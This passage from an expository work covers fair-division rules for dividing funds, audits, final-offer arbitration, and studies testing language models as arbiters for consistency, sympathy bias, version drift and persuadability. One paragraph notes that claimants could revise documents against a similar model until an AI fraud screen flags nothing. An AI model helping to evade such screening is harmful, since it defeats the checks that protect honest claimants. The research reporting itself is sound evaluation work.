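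The researchers tested three small models on the St. Louis households and on emergency patients. Llama's judgements were the least contradictory on all four sets of records. Qwen's rankings were the most repeatable on all four, but its judgements were the most contradictory on three. Making more comparisons improved repeatability without reducing the rate of contradictions, so an office could get a stable ranking from a model whose individual judgements contradict one another. The researchers warn that neither measure would detect a model whose bias was perfectly consistent.

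These models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and current ones may do much better. The method is more useful than the scores, because an office can use it to test any model on 30 of its own cases, with 435 comparisons, without knowing the correct answers.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites research showing that people's own preferences about who should get a kidney are diverse and unstable, so correct answers would be hard to find. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared several prominent AI models' choices with human preferences. The models weighted patients' characteristics very differently from people, and they rarely expressed indecision, even when they had the option of flipping a coin. Further training on a small number of examples often helped with both problems.

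When scores are close, it matters whether the office is willing to flip a coin. X led Y by 0.6 points, and one point of urgency was enough to reverse the order. If assessors often disagree by a point, the office does not know who should come first and could reasonably draw lots. A model that always picks a winner and can always justify it convincingly would hide that uncertainty from both X and Y.

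## Discouraging inflated and false claims

An applicant who knows how a housing score works can tailor answers to it, and a claimant to a fund can ask for more. Suppose an arbiter divides the catering partners' $120,000 in proportion to their claims without checking them. Omar claims $50,000 and gets $30,000. If he claims $100,000 instead, he gets $48,000, and the extra $18,000 comes out of Ruth's and Lena's shares.

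Most people would call it fair that a larger claim should never bring its owner less, but this property also tempts people to inflate their claims. An arbiter who cannot tell valid claims from invalid ones ends up rewarding people for claiming more. Splitting the money equally regardless of claims would remove the temptation, but it would also ignore what people are owed.

### When claiming is free

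Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus (2012), in *A non-cooperative support for equal division in estate division problems*, studied what happens when nobody checks claims. In their game, each person names a claim up to a common limit, and a rule then divides the fund. They assumed that the rule pays out the whole fund when total claims exceed it, treats equal claims equally and never gives a smaller claim more than a larger one. The proportional, equal awards, equal losses and Talmud rules all meet these conditions. Under any such rule, everyone gets an equal share in every equilibrium where people don't randomise.

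The reasoning is short. If Omar claims the limit, nobody has a larger claim, so nobody gets more than he does and his share is at least the average, $40,000. Ruth and Lena can secure $40,000 in the same way. Since the three shares add up to $120,000, nobody can get more than that. (If the limit is below $40,000, everyone just gets the limit.)

Ashlagi and colleagues also replaced the third assumption with a different one, that raising a claim never hurts its owner. The result then holds for up to three people but can fail for four or more. It also holds for four or more if, in addition, nobody can change other people's shares without changing their own.

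An institution that cannot check claims therefore gains little from choosing carefully between these rules, at least if its claimants are shrewd and willing to lie. But many people won't lie, and they can receive less as a result. If Ruth honestly asks for $90,000 while Omar and Lena each ask for the full $120,000, the proportional rule gives her about $32,700 and each of them $43,600. An arbiter who cannot test claims might as well divide the money equally, which would also reduce paperwork.

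### When proof costs money

Most claimants have to find invoices, pay lawyers and risk a penalty if they lie. Zumer and colleagues added these costs to the model in November 2026. Write *t* for what it costs to prove one dollar of a true claim and *f* for what it costs to support one false dollar, including any penalty, where *f* is at least as large as *t*. A claimant ends up with

share − *t* × (true part of the claim) − *f* × (false part of the claim).

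Everyone will report honestly only if claiming their last true dollar brings in at least *t* and claiming an extra false dollar brings in no more than *f*. Otherwise, people will leave out the true dollar or add the false one.

Suppose the fund is $100 and the true claims are $60 and $80. The contested garment rule gives the claimants $40 and $60 respectively. If the first claimant asks for $70, their share rises to $45, so $10 of exaggeration gains $5. Under this rule, every dollar claimed adds 50 cents to the claimant's share, whether it is true or false. People will therefore be honest if proving a true dollar costs at most 50 cents and supporting a false one costs at least 50 cents.

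Under the proportional rule, how much a claimant gains by claiming another dollar depends heavily on the other claims. Suppose two people have true claims of $100 and $1 on a fund of $100. The larger claimant gains only about one cent by claiming the last true dollar, and would leave it out if proving it cost two cents. The smaller claimant could gain almost a dollar by adding a false dollar. If proving a true claim costs anything at all, there are cases in which someone gains by misstating their claim.

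That example involves little money, but others can involve more. If the true claims are $100 and $50 and proof costs 30 cents per dollar, the larger claimant does best by claiming only about $79. Under the contested garment rule, that person would claim the full $100.

Zumer and colleagues calculated what each rule needs if it is to keep people honest whatever the claims are:

| Rule | Proving a true dollar may cost at most | A false dollar must cost at least |
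|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Nothing | $1 |
| Equal awards | Nothing | $1 |
| Equal losses, with *N* claimants (three or more) | Nothing | 1 − 1/*N* dollars |
| Contested garment (two claimants) | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| TAL-1/*N*, with *N* claimants | 1/*N* dollars | 1 − 1/*N* dollars |

These requirements are for the worst case, and the proportional rule often works under much looser conditions. With claims of $60 and $80, it keeps both people honest as long as proof costs no more than about 31 cents per dollar and lies cost at least 41 cents per dollar, a weaker deterrent than the contested garment rule needs. An institution that usually handles claims of similar size therefore has less reason to abandon the proportional rule.

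TAL-1/*N* belongs to the same family as the Talmud rule. It first pays everyone 1/*N* of their claim, then divides the rest so that everyone's remaining loss is as equal as possible. With $100 to divide among claims of $60, $80 and $100, it gives $20, $30 and $50. The ordinary Talmud rule gives $30, $35 and $35. The two larger claimants would still get $35 if they claimed a few dollars less, so they have no reason to pay for proof of those dollars. Under TAL-1/*N*, each true dollar they claim adds at least a third of a dollar to their share.

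No rule of this kind can tolerate a wider range of costs. If *N* people each claim the whole fund, they receive an average of 1/*N* per dollar claimed, so proving an honest claim cannot cost more than that per dollar. If each claims 1/(*N* − 1) of the fund, they receive an average of 1 − 1/*N* per dollar claimed, so supporting a false claim must cost at least that much. With ten claimants, proving each true dollar claimed can cost at most 10 cents, and supporting each false dollar must cost at least 90 cents.

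Proving honest claims can also be very expensive. If proof costs a third of a dollar and the three claimants above are all truthful, they spend $80 proving their claims to a $100 fund. An arbiter who demands more documents to catch liars usually raises this cost. Zumer and colleagues show that TAL-1/*N* is among the rules that minimize the cost while keeping claimants honest, but a cheaper way to verify claims could save far more than changing the rule.

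The model assumes that nobody can claim more than the fund contains. That suits a dispute over who owns a garment, but not the bakery case, where a bank that had lent $300,000 was competing for $200,000. The model also leaves out fixed filing fees and lawyers who take a percentage of the winnings.

### Splitting, merging and shifting claims

People can also increase their shares without overstating what they are owed. They can split a claim under equal awards, as the example of the bakery's bank showed, or pool their claims under equal losses. With $200,000 to divide, equal losses gives the bakery's miller nothing and the landlord $50,000. If they pool their claims, the bakery owes $300,000 to them and $300,000 to the bank, so the pair gets $100,000.

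Under the Talmud rule, whether claimants can gain by merging or splitting their claims depends on the size of the fund. According to earlier research that Zumer and colleagues summarise, merging never benefits them when the fund is less than half the total claims, and splitting never benefits them when it is more.

Creditors can also shift part of a claim to one another. In an example from Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2003), three creditors claim 1, 3 and 3 from a fund of 6. Equal awards gives them 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor transfers one unit of debt to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and each creditor gets 2. The third creditor loses 0.5, and the first two together get 4 instead of 3.5 and can divide the gain privately.

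Under the proportional rule, the total a group receives depends only on the sum of its claims, so its members can't increase that total by shifting, splitting or merging claims. An arbiter using another rule would need to find out who is behind each claim and treat claims with the same owner as one. The proportional rule does not, however, stop people from inventing claims.

### False reports of what people want

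Greta and Hugo face a similar temptation when they divide their mother's estate by Adjusted Winner, which gives each of them the same number of points. Greta's true valuations are 60 points for the house, 10 for the boat and 30 for the paintings, and Hugo's are 50, 30 and 20.

Suppose Greta knows Hugo's points and reports 51, 28 and 21, close to his numbers but a little higher on the items she wants. She keeps the paintings and about 58 per cent of the house, instead of 45 per cent. By her true values she has 65 points, while Hugo has 50.8. The official result looks fair because her false values also give her 50.8 points.

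Hugo could try the same trick by reporting 59, 12 and 29:

| Who misreports | Greta's true points | Hugo's true points |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| Greta | 65.0 | 50.8 |
| Hugo | 50.7 | 62.8 |
| Both | 42.7 | 42.7 |

If both misreport, Greta gets the boat and Hugo gets the paintings, and each ends up with less than half of the total value by their own valuation. A person who reports honestly gets at least half by their own valuation, whatever the other person reports.

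Aziz and colleagues showed that this game may have no stable pair of reports under the usual way of breaking ties, but it always has a nearly stable pair in which one person is honest and the other reports almost the same numbers. If the procedure uses better information to break ties, exactly stable pairs of reports always exist. Under those reports, neither person envies the other, judged by their true values, and the total value is at least three quarters of what honest reports would have produced.

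The practical defence is to keep each heir's points secret from the other. Greta takes a risk if she misreports without good information about Hugo's points, so an arbiter should collect both lists before showing either to anyone. A model that talks to both heirs should not carry hints from one conversation into the other. Siblings may know each other's tastes anyway, but even then a lawyer can tell an honest client that half of the value is guaranteed.

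### Evidence, audits and fines

Requiring evidence can help prevent false claims about money, but a strict requirement rejects honest people who have lost their documents along with liars. Many of the American kidney patients who were owed extra waiting time could not get it because they lacked old laboratory records.

Random audits put less of the burden on honest people, because most of them never have to prove anything. Suppose a lie gains *G* if nobody checks it, and a liar who is caught loses the gain and pays a fine *F*. Lying does not pay on average if the probability of an audit is at least

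*G* / (*G* + *F*).

If the van doesn't count as capital, falsely claiming a $20,000 loan would gain Omar $15,000 under the partners' agreement. A $15,000 fine would deter him if the arbiter checked half of such claims. With a $45,000 fine, the arbiter would need to check only a quarter.

In *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards*, Ertemel (2026) asked which division rule needs the fewest audits. In the model, everyone has the same documented claim, and some people are also owed an extra amount that is expensive to check. The fund can cover all the documented claims but not all the extra amounts. Asbestos compensation trusts are somewhat similar. They make standard payments to people who meet set medical and exposure criteria, and they individually review claims from people who want the trust to consider more.

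Among rules that pay out as much of the fund as the claims allow, treat equal claims equally and never pay more than the claim, equal awards is the only one that needs the fewest audits for every combination of reports. It protects the documented claims and therefore leaves the least money for people who add a false one. Suppose two people each have a documented claim of $1,000 and can ask for another $2,000. The fund is $3,000 and the fine is $1,000. If one person asks for the extra amount, they receive $2,000 under equal awards and so gain $1,000 by lying, which means the arbiter must audit half of such claims to deter them. Under the proportional rule they receive $2,250, which raises the required audit rate to at least 56 per cent and cuts the honest claimant's share to $750.

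How the arbiter picks people to audit also affects how much a liar can expect to get. Suppose the fund is $4,000 and both people lie. If the arbiter tosses a separate coin for each person, four outcomes are equally likely. A liar gets $2,000 if neither person is audited, $3,000 if only the other one is, and nothing in the remaining two cases, because the fine cancels out the documented $1,000. The average is $1,250, which is more than the $1,000 that honesty would bring, because a liar gains when the arbiter catches only the other one. If the arbiter tosses a single coin and audits both people or neither, lying brings $1,000 on average, the same as honesty.

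Ertemel's result seems to contradict that of Zumer and colleagues, in whose model equal awards is one of the worst rules for encouraging honesty, but the models differ in who pays for proof. In Ertemel's model the authority pays for the audits, so honest people lose nothing by claiming everything they are owed. When claimants have to pay, those who have already proved enough to receive the equal payment gain nothing by proving the rest of their claim. The equal awards rule therefore suits a public fund with its own investigators better than a dispute in which each side hires lawyers.

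Ertemel also assumes that audits are never wrong. If audits are sometimes wrong, heavy fines will ruin some honest people. Some inflated claims are also made in good faith. Omar asked for $50,000 when the agreement entitled him to $45,000, and people tend to judge fairness in their own favour. A fair system would fine Omar for inventing a loan but not for misreading the contract, and it would not fine Lena for arguing that her van counts as capital.

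### Making the arbiter pick one side's figure

In final-offer arbitration, each side submits a figure and the arbitrator has to choose one of the figures. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can choose any amount, so a side risks nothing by making an extravagant demand. Baseball has used final-offer arbitration for salary disputes since the 1970s, and the United States has used it for disputes over certain medical bills since 2022.

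Suppose a builder and a client disagree about the price of extra work. The arbitrator's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between $30,000 and $50,000, and the arbitrator will award whichever side's figure is closer to that estimate. The client offers $30,000. If the builder asks for $50,000, each figure has an even chance of being chosen, and the builder's expected payment is $40,000. If the builder asks for $60,000, the chance of winning falls to a quarter and the expected payment falls to $37,500. If the arbitrator split the difference instead, raising the demand from $50,000 to $60,000 would raise the payment from $40,000 to $45,000.

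The builder still does best by asking for $50,000, the top of the plausible range. In theory, final offers eliminate implausible demands but not optimistic ones. If both sides could run an AI arbiter's model before making their offers, they might be able to predict its estimate much more precisely, and their best offers would move closer together.

In *Final Offer Arbitration With Asymmetric Evidence*, Kim, Promi and colleagues tested what offers people make when one side has the stronger case. Participants' offers were generally less aggressive than the theory predicts, and closer to it when the arbitrator's views varied less. But participants became more aggressive as the arbitrator leaned further in their favour, so final-offer arbitration may be least effective at restraining the side that expects to win.

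Final offers can also make it harder to settle. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which the share of negotiations ending in a dispute was 5 to 12 percentage points higher under final offers than under conventional arbitration. In most of that research, the two sides negotiated first and submitted final offers only if the talks failed.

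Dorobiala and colleagues also tested the reverse order. They paired 204 students, and one student in each pair had to pay the other. The recipient knew whether the case was strong or weak, while the payer knew only that it had a one-in-three chance of being strong. Disputes cost each side 75 cents.

| Procedure | Negotiations that ended in a dispute |
|---|---|
| Conventional arbitration | 41% |
| Final offers after negotiation | 56% |
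| Final offers before negotiation | 37% |

The difference between 41 and 37 per cent could easily be chance, but 56 per cent is clearly higher than both. When final offers came last, 35 per cent of the payers' settlement offers were too low for even a recipient with a weak case to accept, compared with 5 per cent under conventional arbitration. The payers apparently missed that a recipient with a weak case can gain by refusing, because a payer who meets a refusal will suspect a strong case and submit a generous final figure. Payers therefore had to offer at least $1.80 to settle with such a recipient, compared with $1.00 under conventional arbitration. Most of the offers that were too low would have been reasonable under conventional arbitration.

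An arbiter that uses final offers should therefore collect them early and leave time to negotiate. The American Arbitration Association's default rules already do this, with offers exchanged two weeks before the hearing. The evidence on final offers is mixed, however. Kritikos's *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior* found that about a tenth of negotiations ended in a dispute with no arbitration, only slightly more with final-offer arbitration, and a third with conventional arbitration. Dickinson's *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution* found that a mixture of the two procedures produced the most disputes, although in theory it should bring the sides together.

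More moderate demands do not guarantee better decisions. Until 1996, New Jersey's default for police and firefighters' wage disputes was final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's offer. It then switched to conventional arbitration, which lets the arbitrator set a different wage. Kong, Silveira and Tang, in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, used a model based on the earlier cases to estimate what would have happened in the later ones under the old system. Under conventional arbitration, the two sides' offers were more than twice as far apart and gave the arbitrator information less than half as precise. Even so, conventional awards came closer to the wage that state law would consider ideal, because arbitrators did not have to choose between two wrong figures. Nobody can observe that ideal wage, so this conclusion depends on the model.

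Final offers are most useful when the arbiter can judge which of two figures is more reasonable but would struggle to calculate one. When a dispute has several parts, the arbiter can ask each side for one offer covering every part. *Multidimensional Arbitration* (Deck, Pecorino and Powers, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people making such offers asked for more on the issues that mattered most to them and gave way on the others. Both sides' payoffs were higher than when the arbiter chose issue by issue or was free to impose any result.

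### AI-written claims in volume

A language model can turn a few notes or an invented story into a polished claim. The arbitration experiments above did not test how this affects claims, and neither Zumer and colleagues nor Ertemel discusses it, so the effect can only be inferred. Their models do show which costs to watch.

Suppose two people are claiming from a fund under the contested garment rule, and AI cuts the cost of preparing any claim by 80 per cent. The figures are invented:

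| Cost per dollar claimed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a true claim | 20 cents | 4 cents |
| Preparing a false claim | 35 cents | 7 cents |
| Expected penalty for a false claim | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| Total for a false claim | 55 cents | 27 cents |

When AI makes claims cheaper to write, two honest people with true claims of $60 and $80 on a fund of $100 save more than $22 between them. But each false dollar claimed still gains 50 cents and now costs only 27, including an expected penalty of 20 cents, so lying is profitable. To deter it again, the arbiter would have to raise the expected penalty to 43 cents. The expense of writing claims used to help deter lies, and the arbiter must now rely almost entirely on penalties and checks.

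Audits deter lying less as the number of claims grows. If an office can audit 100 claims a month and receives 400, it checks a quarter of them, and a fine of three times the gain is enough to deter lying. If easier drafting raises the number to 2,000, the office checks one in 20, and the fine has to be 19 times the gain, even if all the additional claims are honest. Few institutions could lawfully impose a fine that large, and many claimants could not pay it.

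AI can also reduce the work of checking claims. Suppose a model screens all 2,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and flags 60 per cent of the false claims and 2 per cent of the honest ones. The office's staff can review all 98 flagged claims, of which 60 are false and 38 are honest. This would catch far more false claims than auditing 98 at random, but it would be wrong to fine anyone on the basis of a flag alone.

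The screening will get worse if claimants can run a similar model and revise their documents until nothing looks suspicious. Checks against records the claimant does not control, such as a bank's own statement or a courier's tracking data, are much harder to defeat this way. A refundable deposit could also help, since honest claimants would get it back and liars would risk losing it. But it would have to be small enough for poor claimants to afford, and a small deposit will not deter someone who hopes to gain thousands.

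By making claims easier to write, AI may also affect the choice of procedure. Fluet and Gabuthy (2014) modelled arbitration in which each side can spend money to make its case look better than it is. In their model, final-offer arbitration reduces this spending but leads to less accurate awards. Conventional arbitration does better when accuracy matters a lot or when the two sides are similarly good at exaggerating their claims. If AI gives a tenant and a large landlord similar ability to write a convincing claim, the case for final-offer arbitration becomes weaker.

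## Testing a language model as the decision-maker

The catering partners can test a model before trusting it to divide their $120,000, because their partnership agreement fixes everyone's share for each of the four combinations of findings about the loan and the van. They could write four case files, each with evidence that plainly supports a different combination, and check whether the model reaches the right amounts.

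The partners should also check whether submitting the same file twice gives the same result, and whether Lena gets the same amount when the file lists her first instead of last. Adding Omar's medical debts should not change a division by capital. Under a rule based on need, though, a model that ignored those debts would fail, so the partners have to settle the rule before they can say which facts are irrelevant.

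### Following the prescribed law

The best evidence that a model can follow a rule comes from a repeat of an experiment first run on 61 US federal judges. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the file that the judges had read. It describes a woman who was severely injured in a car her friend was driving. A court has valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her all of it, while Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

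Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, who designed the original experiment, varied where the accident happened, which court heard the case and which of the two people seemed more deserving. Wyoming courts follow a firm rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts use a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both people lived, which was Nebraska when the accident happened in Kansas and Kansas when it happened in Nebraska. Each of the eight versions therefore had one answer they counted as correct.

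GPT-5 gave the correct answer in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. The judges gave it 52 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, but GPT-4o scored 90 per cent, o4-mini 79 per cent and GPT-4.1 only 50 per cent. GPT-4.1 applied South Dakota's standard correctly every time but never applied Wyoming's rule correctly, perhaps because it preferred the law of the shared home state regardless of which court heard the case. Anyone testing a model should therefore look at its score on each rule separately.

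Part of the gap between GPT-5 and the judges depends on what counts as correct. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard allows only one answer, since a court may also weigh other connections to a state. Averaged over the four versions for each court, the judges followed Wyoming's rule about 77 per cent of the time and South Dakota's standard, which arguably gave them a choice, about 45 per cent. The judges also had only 50 minutes, and only about eight of them handled each version.

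GPT-5 was given the relevant statutes and cases, and its perfect score on one legal question is weak evidence of how it would do on others. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested models on cases governed by different versions of a statute. All nine set-ups in the main comparison correctly decided more than 70 per cent of the cases under the new version, but less than 25 per cent of those under the old one. The newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models also did worse on the old law. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41 per cent on old-law cases at its lowest effort setting and 33 per cent at its highest. This matters for disputes about old contracts, which may depend on the law as it stood years ago.

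Models can also make mistakes when rules contain exceptions to exceptions. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), every leading model got all 43 cases in one test set right, but several failed on rules with these nested exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly classed a 59-year-old veteran as ineligible in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 got the case right every time.

### Sympathy and other irrelevant facts

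An earlier experiment tested whether a likeable defendant gets a better result. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges and 91 law students had already decided. In one version the defendant regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, and in another he mocked the tribunal. The file contained a precedent that supported either upholding or reversing the conviction.

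When the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs. About 91 per cent of the students did the same, but only 40 per cent of the judges. Overall, the judges were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant, while GPT-4o and the students mostly followed the precedent.

None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, and the researchers found its influence only by changing the defendant and comparing the results. A model's explanation could be just as uninformative, so the partners should change a fact and run the case again instead of relying on it.

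Posner and Saran repeated the experiment in eight set-ups with models that could read the full file, and sympathy affected the decisions in four of them. In one of the four, the sympathetic defendant did worse. Sympathy had not affected GPT-4o's decisions when it decided the appeal as a judge, but it did affect them when the researchers asked the model to assess the lower court's decision as a legal scholar. An institution that rewrites its instructions should therefore repeat its tests, even if the model is the same.

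*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models showed less of a halo effect than people do. In a halo effect, something like high social status improves how someone's conduct is judged. But the models showed more of the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them. That could matter in a dispute where one claimant has a moving story and the other has only an invoice.

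The results for names are more reassuring, at least for narrow questions. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a tool for reviewing debt cases that the defendant has not contested. The researchers ran 155 cases eight times each, replacing the defendant's name with names that suggested different races and genders. Accuracy never differed by more than 0.76 percentage points. The researchers think this is partly because the tool checks specific facts and has to cite passages from the file, which leaves little room for bias. Asking a model whether Lena "deserves" more than Omar would leave much more room for bias. The researchers have not tested whether addresses or spending patterns affect the results.

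### When following the letter is a fault

Posner and Saran warn that departing from the letter of the law can be good judging, and that a model that never does so could be dangerous. They do not conclude that GPT-5 is a better judge than the humans.

In the car accident case, the judges seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31 per cent of their decisions, although Klerman and Spamann's reading of the law required it in 46 per cent. The shortfall was 17 percentage points under South Dakota's flexible standard and 8 under Wyoming's rule. Perhaps the judges thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages, and used whatever discretion they had to avoid doing so. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down a similar cap in that state because it violated the right to a jury trial.

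On this view, it is a bad sign that GPT-4o decided the war crimes appeal much as law students did. Posner asked in a lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?", as reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Experienced judges may know when a rule would produce a result that its authors never intended or that the public would not accept.

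But people can also depart from the law for bad reasons. The judges in the war crimes case favoured a defendant for qualities that were probably irrelevant to his guilt, and because they never gave this reason, nobody could challenge it. It is also unclear how to get a model to depart from a rule only when it should. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should consider more than formal rules, it still upheld the conviction every time and just added policy arguments for doing what the precedent required.

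Under the literal terms of the partners' agreement, Lena gets nothing if the van does not count. If all three had thought about that rule and accepted it, a model that gave her money anyway would be taking it from Ruth and Omar. But they signed a template without much thought, so a human arbitrator might look harder for a legal reason to help her. The partners could instruct the model to refer the case to a person if anyone who did a third or more of the work would get nothing, and then test whether it follows that instruction. Posner and Saran suggest something similar for courts, where AI would decide low-stakes disputes that call for applying rules mechanically and human judges would review the results.

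### Giving the same answer twice

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarised 500 federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one, and asked three models 20 times which party should win. They used settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible. To explain what is wrong with a model whose answers change for no reason, they cite a case in which the Virginia Supreme Court removed a judge who had settled a child custody question by tossing a coin.

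| Model | Cases in which the 20 answers were not all the same |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% |

A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next, which makes the inconsistency hard to detect from a single decision. If a model would find for Ruth in 14 of 20 runs and for Lena in the other six, whoever loses will receive a competent explanation with no sign that the outcome depended on chance.

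These models are old. The closest thing to a retest is *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026). It used 15 split appeals, five from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 saw only the facts and the legal question, they gave their most common answer 89 to 97 per cent of the time. These figures don't show how much models have improved, because the earlier study counted a case as unstable if even one answer in 20 differed.

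Stability also depends on the task. The National Law Review describes a test in which models were almost perfectly consistent on multiple-choice questions, but on complex legal tasks the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached the same conclusion by the same reasoning only 57 per cent of the time. Knowledge tests can also mislead about competence. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the qualifying exam for a Polish tribunal that hears public procurement disputes. The models did well enough on the knowledge test, but none passed the part that required writing a judgment.

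Repeated runs will not catch a mistake that a model makes every time. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) asked leading models each question from a law school admission test five times. The models made few errors on one official test, but they repeated those errors in all five answers, so a majority vote could not correct them. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found the same problem with questions about contracts. Testers can use repeated runs to help find close cases, but they need cases with known answers to find mistakes.

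### Who chooses the model

The choice of model had a large effect on who won in a test of real customer disputes at Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. The disputes were about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and contested charges. In the test, described by Wolters Kluwer, two versions of Claude disagreed on 11 of 99 cases. All the models had the same instructions and decision rules as the human jurors who originally decided the disputes.

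| Model | Cases won by the consumer, out of 99 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 |

The human jurors' results were closer to those of Claude Opus 4.7. Ten of the 11 changes in the next version favoured the company. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would occur about 1 per cent of the time.

In one dispute, a customer challenged a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no authentication evidence linking the customer to the charge. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 also found Lemon's defence weak but still required the customer to prove the case. Neither approach is obviously wrong. The instructions apparently left unclear who had to prove what, and the model update would probably have mattered less if Lemon had settled that in its rules.

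All three researchers who ran the test have positions at Kleros, the company that supplied Lemon's human jurors. Kleros pays crowds of people to decide disputes and so competes with AI arbiters, which gave the researchers an interest in finding that single models are unreliable. They also recommend large panels chosen at random, which is close to what Kleros sells. They have published their data, which makes the results easier to check. However, they do not report how often one version of Claude would have changed its decisions if given the same 99 cases again, so variation between runs may explain some of the 11 changes. Nobody knows how many of the disputes the consumers should have won.

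The choice of model also mattered in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, a Vanderbilt Law School paper that tested whether five AI systems would recommend breaking a contract for a more profitable offer if the other side could be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. Both were highly consistent, and a company that often breaks contracts would have a clear reason to prefer GPT-5.

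A company that writes its customers' contracts can usually also choose the model that decides their disputes. It could run a thousand old disputes through several models and specify in the contract the one that costs it least, and few customers would notice. The Kleros paper suggests adapting safeguards that arbitration already uses, such as lists of approved arbitrators, disclosure and the right to object. A neutral body could publish the models' results on a common set of cases, and each decision could include the model's name and version. For customers with $60 at stake, an approved list would probably help more than a right to object, which hardly anyone would use.

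Naming the exact version protects both sides from an update that favours one of them, but only while the supplier keeps that version running. Suttle and Lillis had to replace Gemini 3 Pro partway through their research because Google had withdrawn it. A contract that names a version should also say how the parties will choose a replacement. They could avoid needing one by keeping their own copy of a model that its developer has published for download, though it might be weaker. Even a fixed version can give different answers from run to run. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which tested models as judges of other AI systems' answers, re-ran 15 comparisons between those systems. Two failed to hold up because the same judge's verdicts changed between runs, and another three because different judges disagreed.

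A panel of models can reduce some of these problems. If three models each make mistakes in 10 per cent of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will be wrong in 2.8 per cent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results offer some support for this, because a case that made one model unstable often did not affect the others. But the models they tested agreed with one another in 70 to 79 per cent of answers and with the real courts in only 46 to 54 per cent. Some of the agreement between models may come from shared leanings, which a vote would not remove.

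Whoever picks the panel still has considerable power over the results. From the Lemon figures, we can work out that a majority of ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 would have found for the consumer in between four and seven of the 99 cases, while Opus 4.7 alone did so in 14.

Panels may be more useful for finding doubtful cases than for deciding them. *Jagged Judges* (2026), in which Meta researchers tested nine models on tasks such as detecting toxic text, found that disagreement within a panel was the best quick sign that a model's verdict would change under pressure. An institution could let a unanimous panel decide small claims and send split decisions to a person.

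### How much the advocate matters

A fair decision-maker has to listen to arguments, but its decisions should not depend too much on who can afford the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis measured persuadability, or how much a decision depends on the advocate's skill when the case stays the same.

The 15 cases came from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. All had divided the appeal judges, so either side could reasonably have won. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. The judge was a different model or, sometimes, one that had also served as an advocate. It received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. The researchers tested 20 judge set-ups and assigned the advocates to sides at random, so that an advocate could not keep winning just because it had the better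 side.

If two advocates meet *n* times and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the cases, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / (2*n*).

The value *p* is the stronger advocate's rate of winning minus 0.5. It is 0 if the advocates split the cases evenly, 0.25 if one wins 75 out of 100, and 0.5 if one wins them all.

Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all the pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58 and 70 per cent of the time. In the most unequal pairing, the figure ranged from 63 to just over 90 per cent, depending on the judge. This table gives the results for six judges when the advocates had seen only the facts and the legal question:

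| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, average | Stronger advocate wins, most unequal pair | Result changes when the order is reversed | Answer changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 69% | 87% | 24% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5 nano | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

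(The last two Gemini figures are for version 3.1. GPT-5 nano used its minimal reasoning setting, and the others used the higher of the two settings tested.)

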